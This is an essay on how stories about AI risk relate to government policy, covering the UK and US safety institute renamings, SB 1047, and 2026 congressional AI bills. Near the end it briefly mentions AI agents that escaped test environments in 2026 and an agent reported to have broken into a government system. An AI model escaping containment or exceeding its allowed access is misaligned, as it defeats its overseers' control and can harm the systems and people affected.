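In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories about AI risk narrow the choices governments consider. They compare one text from each of three camps: MIRI's summary of the danger from superintelligence, the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR. MIRI wants international limits on AI, Andreessen regards regulation as an obstacle to progress, and DAIR wants affected communities to be able to refuse a harmful system.

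One text from each camp can show what its writers want, but not whether any official acted on it. The reasons officials give for their decisions are better evidence of that, though officials can have unstated motives.

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park. The government said the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office.

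Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. That was partly true, since five months later it opened a fund for alignment research, a concern of the existential-risk community. But the government explicitly set aside one of the fairness researchers' main concerns. Origin stories played no visible part in the decision to adopt the new name. Kyle could have presented security as a return to the field's roots in engineering or wartime research, but he spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI against them.

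In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would serve as industry's main government contact for testing AI, examine risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign models, and oppose foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. Lutnick justified the change by saying that people had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. His story about the past concerned recent policy rather than who founded AI safety.

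The existential-risk community also kept some influence at the centre after the change of name. Transformer reported after the renaming that the centre's head of safety was Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Students are also learning the new vocabulary. The BASIS syllabus opens with two readings from 2025 on AI safety and AI security, one of them about how to tell the two apart. The renamings may or may not have prompted that choice, but the distinction became important in government the same year.

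### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. An agency that buys a program to sort its post will call it Super Intelligence but must follow the same law as before.

Under the order, Bostrom's word also covers systems that do one simple task. Officials will need another word for the machines he had in mind, which could make those machines harder to discuss. The President adopted the existential-risk community's best-known term without the community's warning. There is no sign that an origin story caused the change or that anyone used one to justify it.

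### Whose problems reach the law

Two earlier documents show how much the meaning of "safety" can vary. Wang compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a California bill mainly about AI that could cause mass casualties or very large financial losses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A hiring program that rejected women for being women would violate the Blueprint's principles, but SB 1047 would not have covered it.

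Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that different groups can use together without agreeing on what it means. This helps them cooperate, but it can also hide a choice about which group's problems come first. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, challenged that choice at the time of the 2023 summit. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, then asked, "is that not existential for her?"

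One of SB 1047's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. The existential-risk community therefore influenced the bill through an organisation with a policy to promote. Wang later traced the fears behind the bill to early cybernetics to explain where the policy came from, but that much earlier cause is harder to document.

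The community's overall influence is harder to judge. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw its concerns in a Senate group's plan for AI policy but noted that an open letter calling for a pause had not slowed development. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that donors also pay to place journalists in major newsrooms, and that people from AI safety have made up about a fifth of *Time* magazine's recent lists of influential people in AI. Metcalf adds that donors pay for fellowships in Congress. These are plausible routes into policy, but showing their effect would require evidence that the journalists wrote or the fellows drafted things that others would not have.

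*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress on the most advanced AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

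These three proposals combine concerns from several lineages. Safety engineers would recognise approval before release, which regulators already require for aircraft and medicines. Limits on the growth of abilities address the danger that Good described in 1965. Liability for unintended actions would cover agents like those that escaped from test environments in 2026. None of these main measures targets unequal error rates, the problem that fairness researchers have documented best. But all three proposals would let states keep stricter laws.

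Origin stories play no visible part in the proposals. The incidents of 2026 are a more likely cause, because they gave legislators recent examples of the harm they wanted to prevent. A senator can respond to a report that an AI agent broke into a government system without knowing whether Wiener or Yudkowsky warned of it first.
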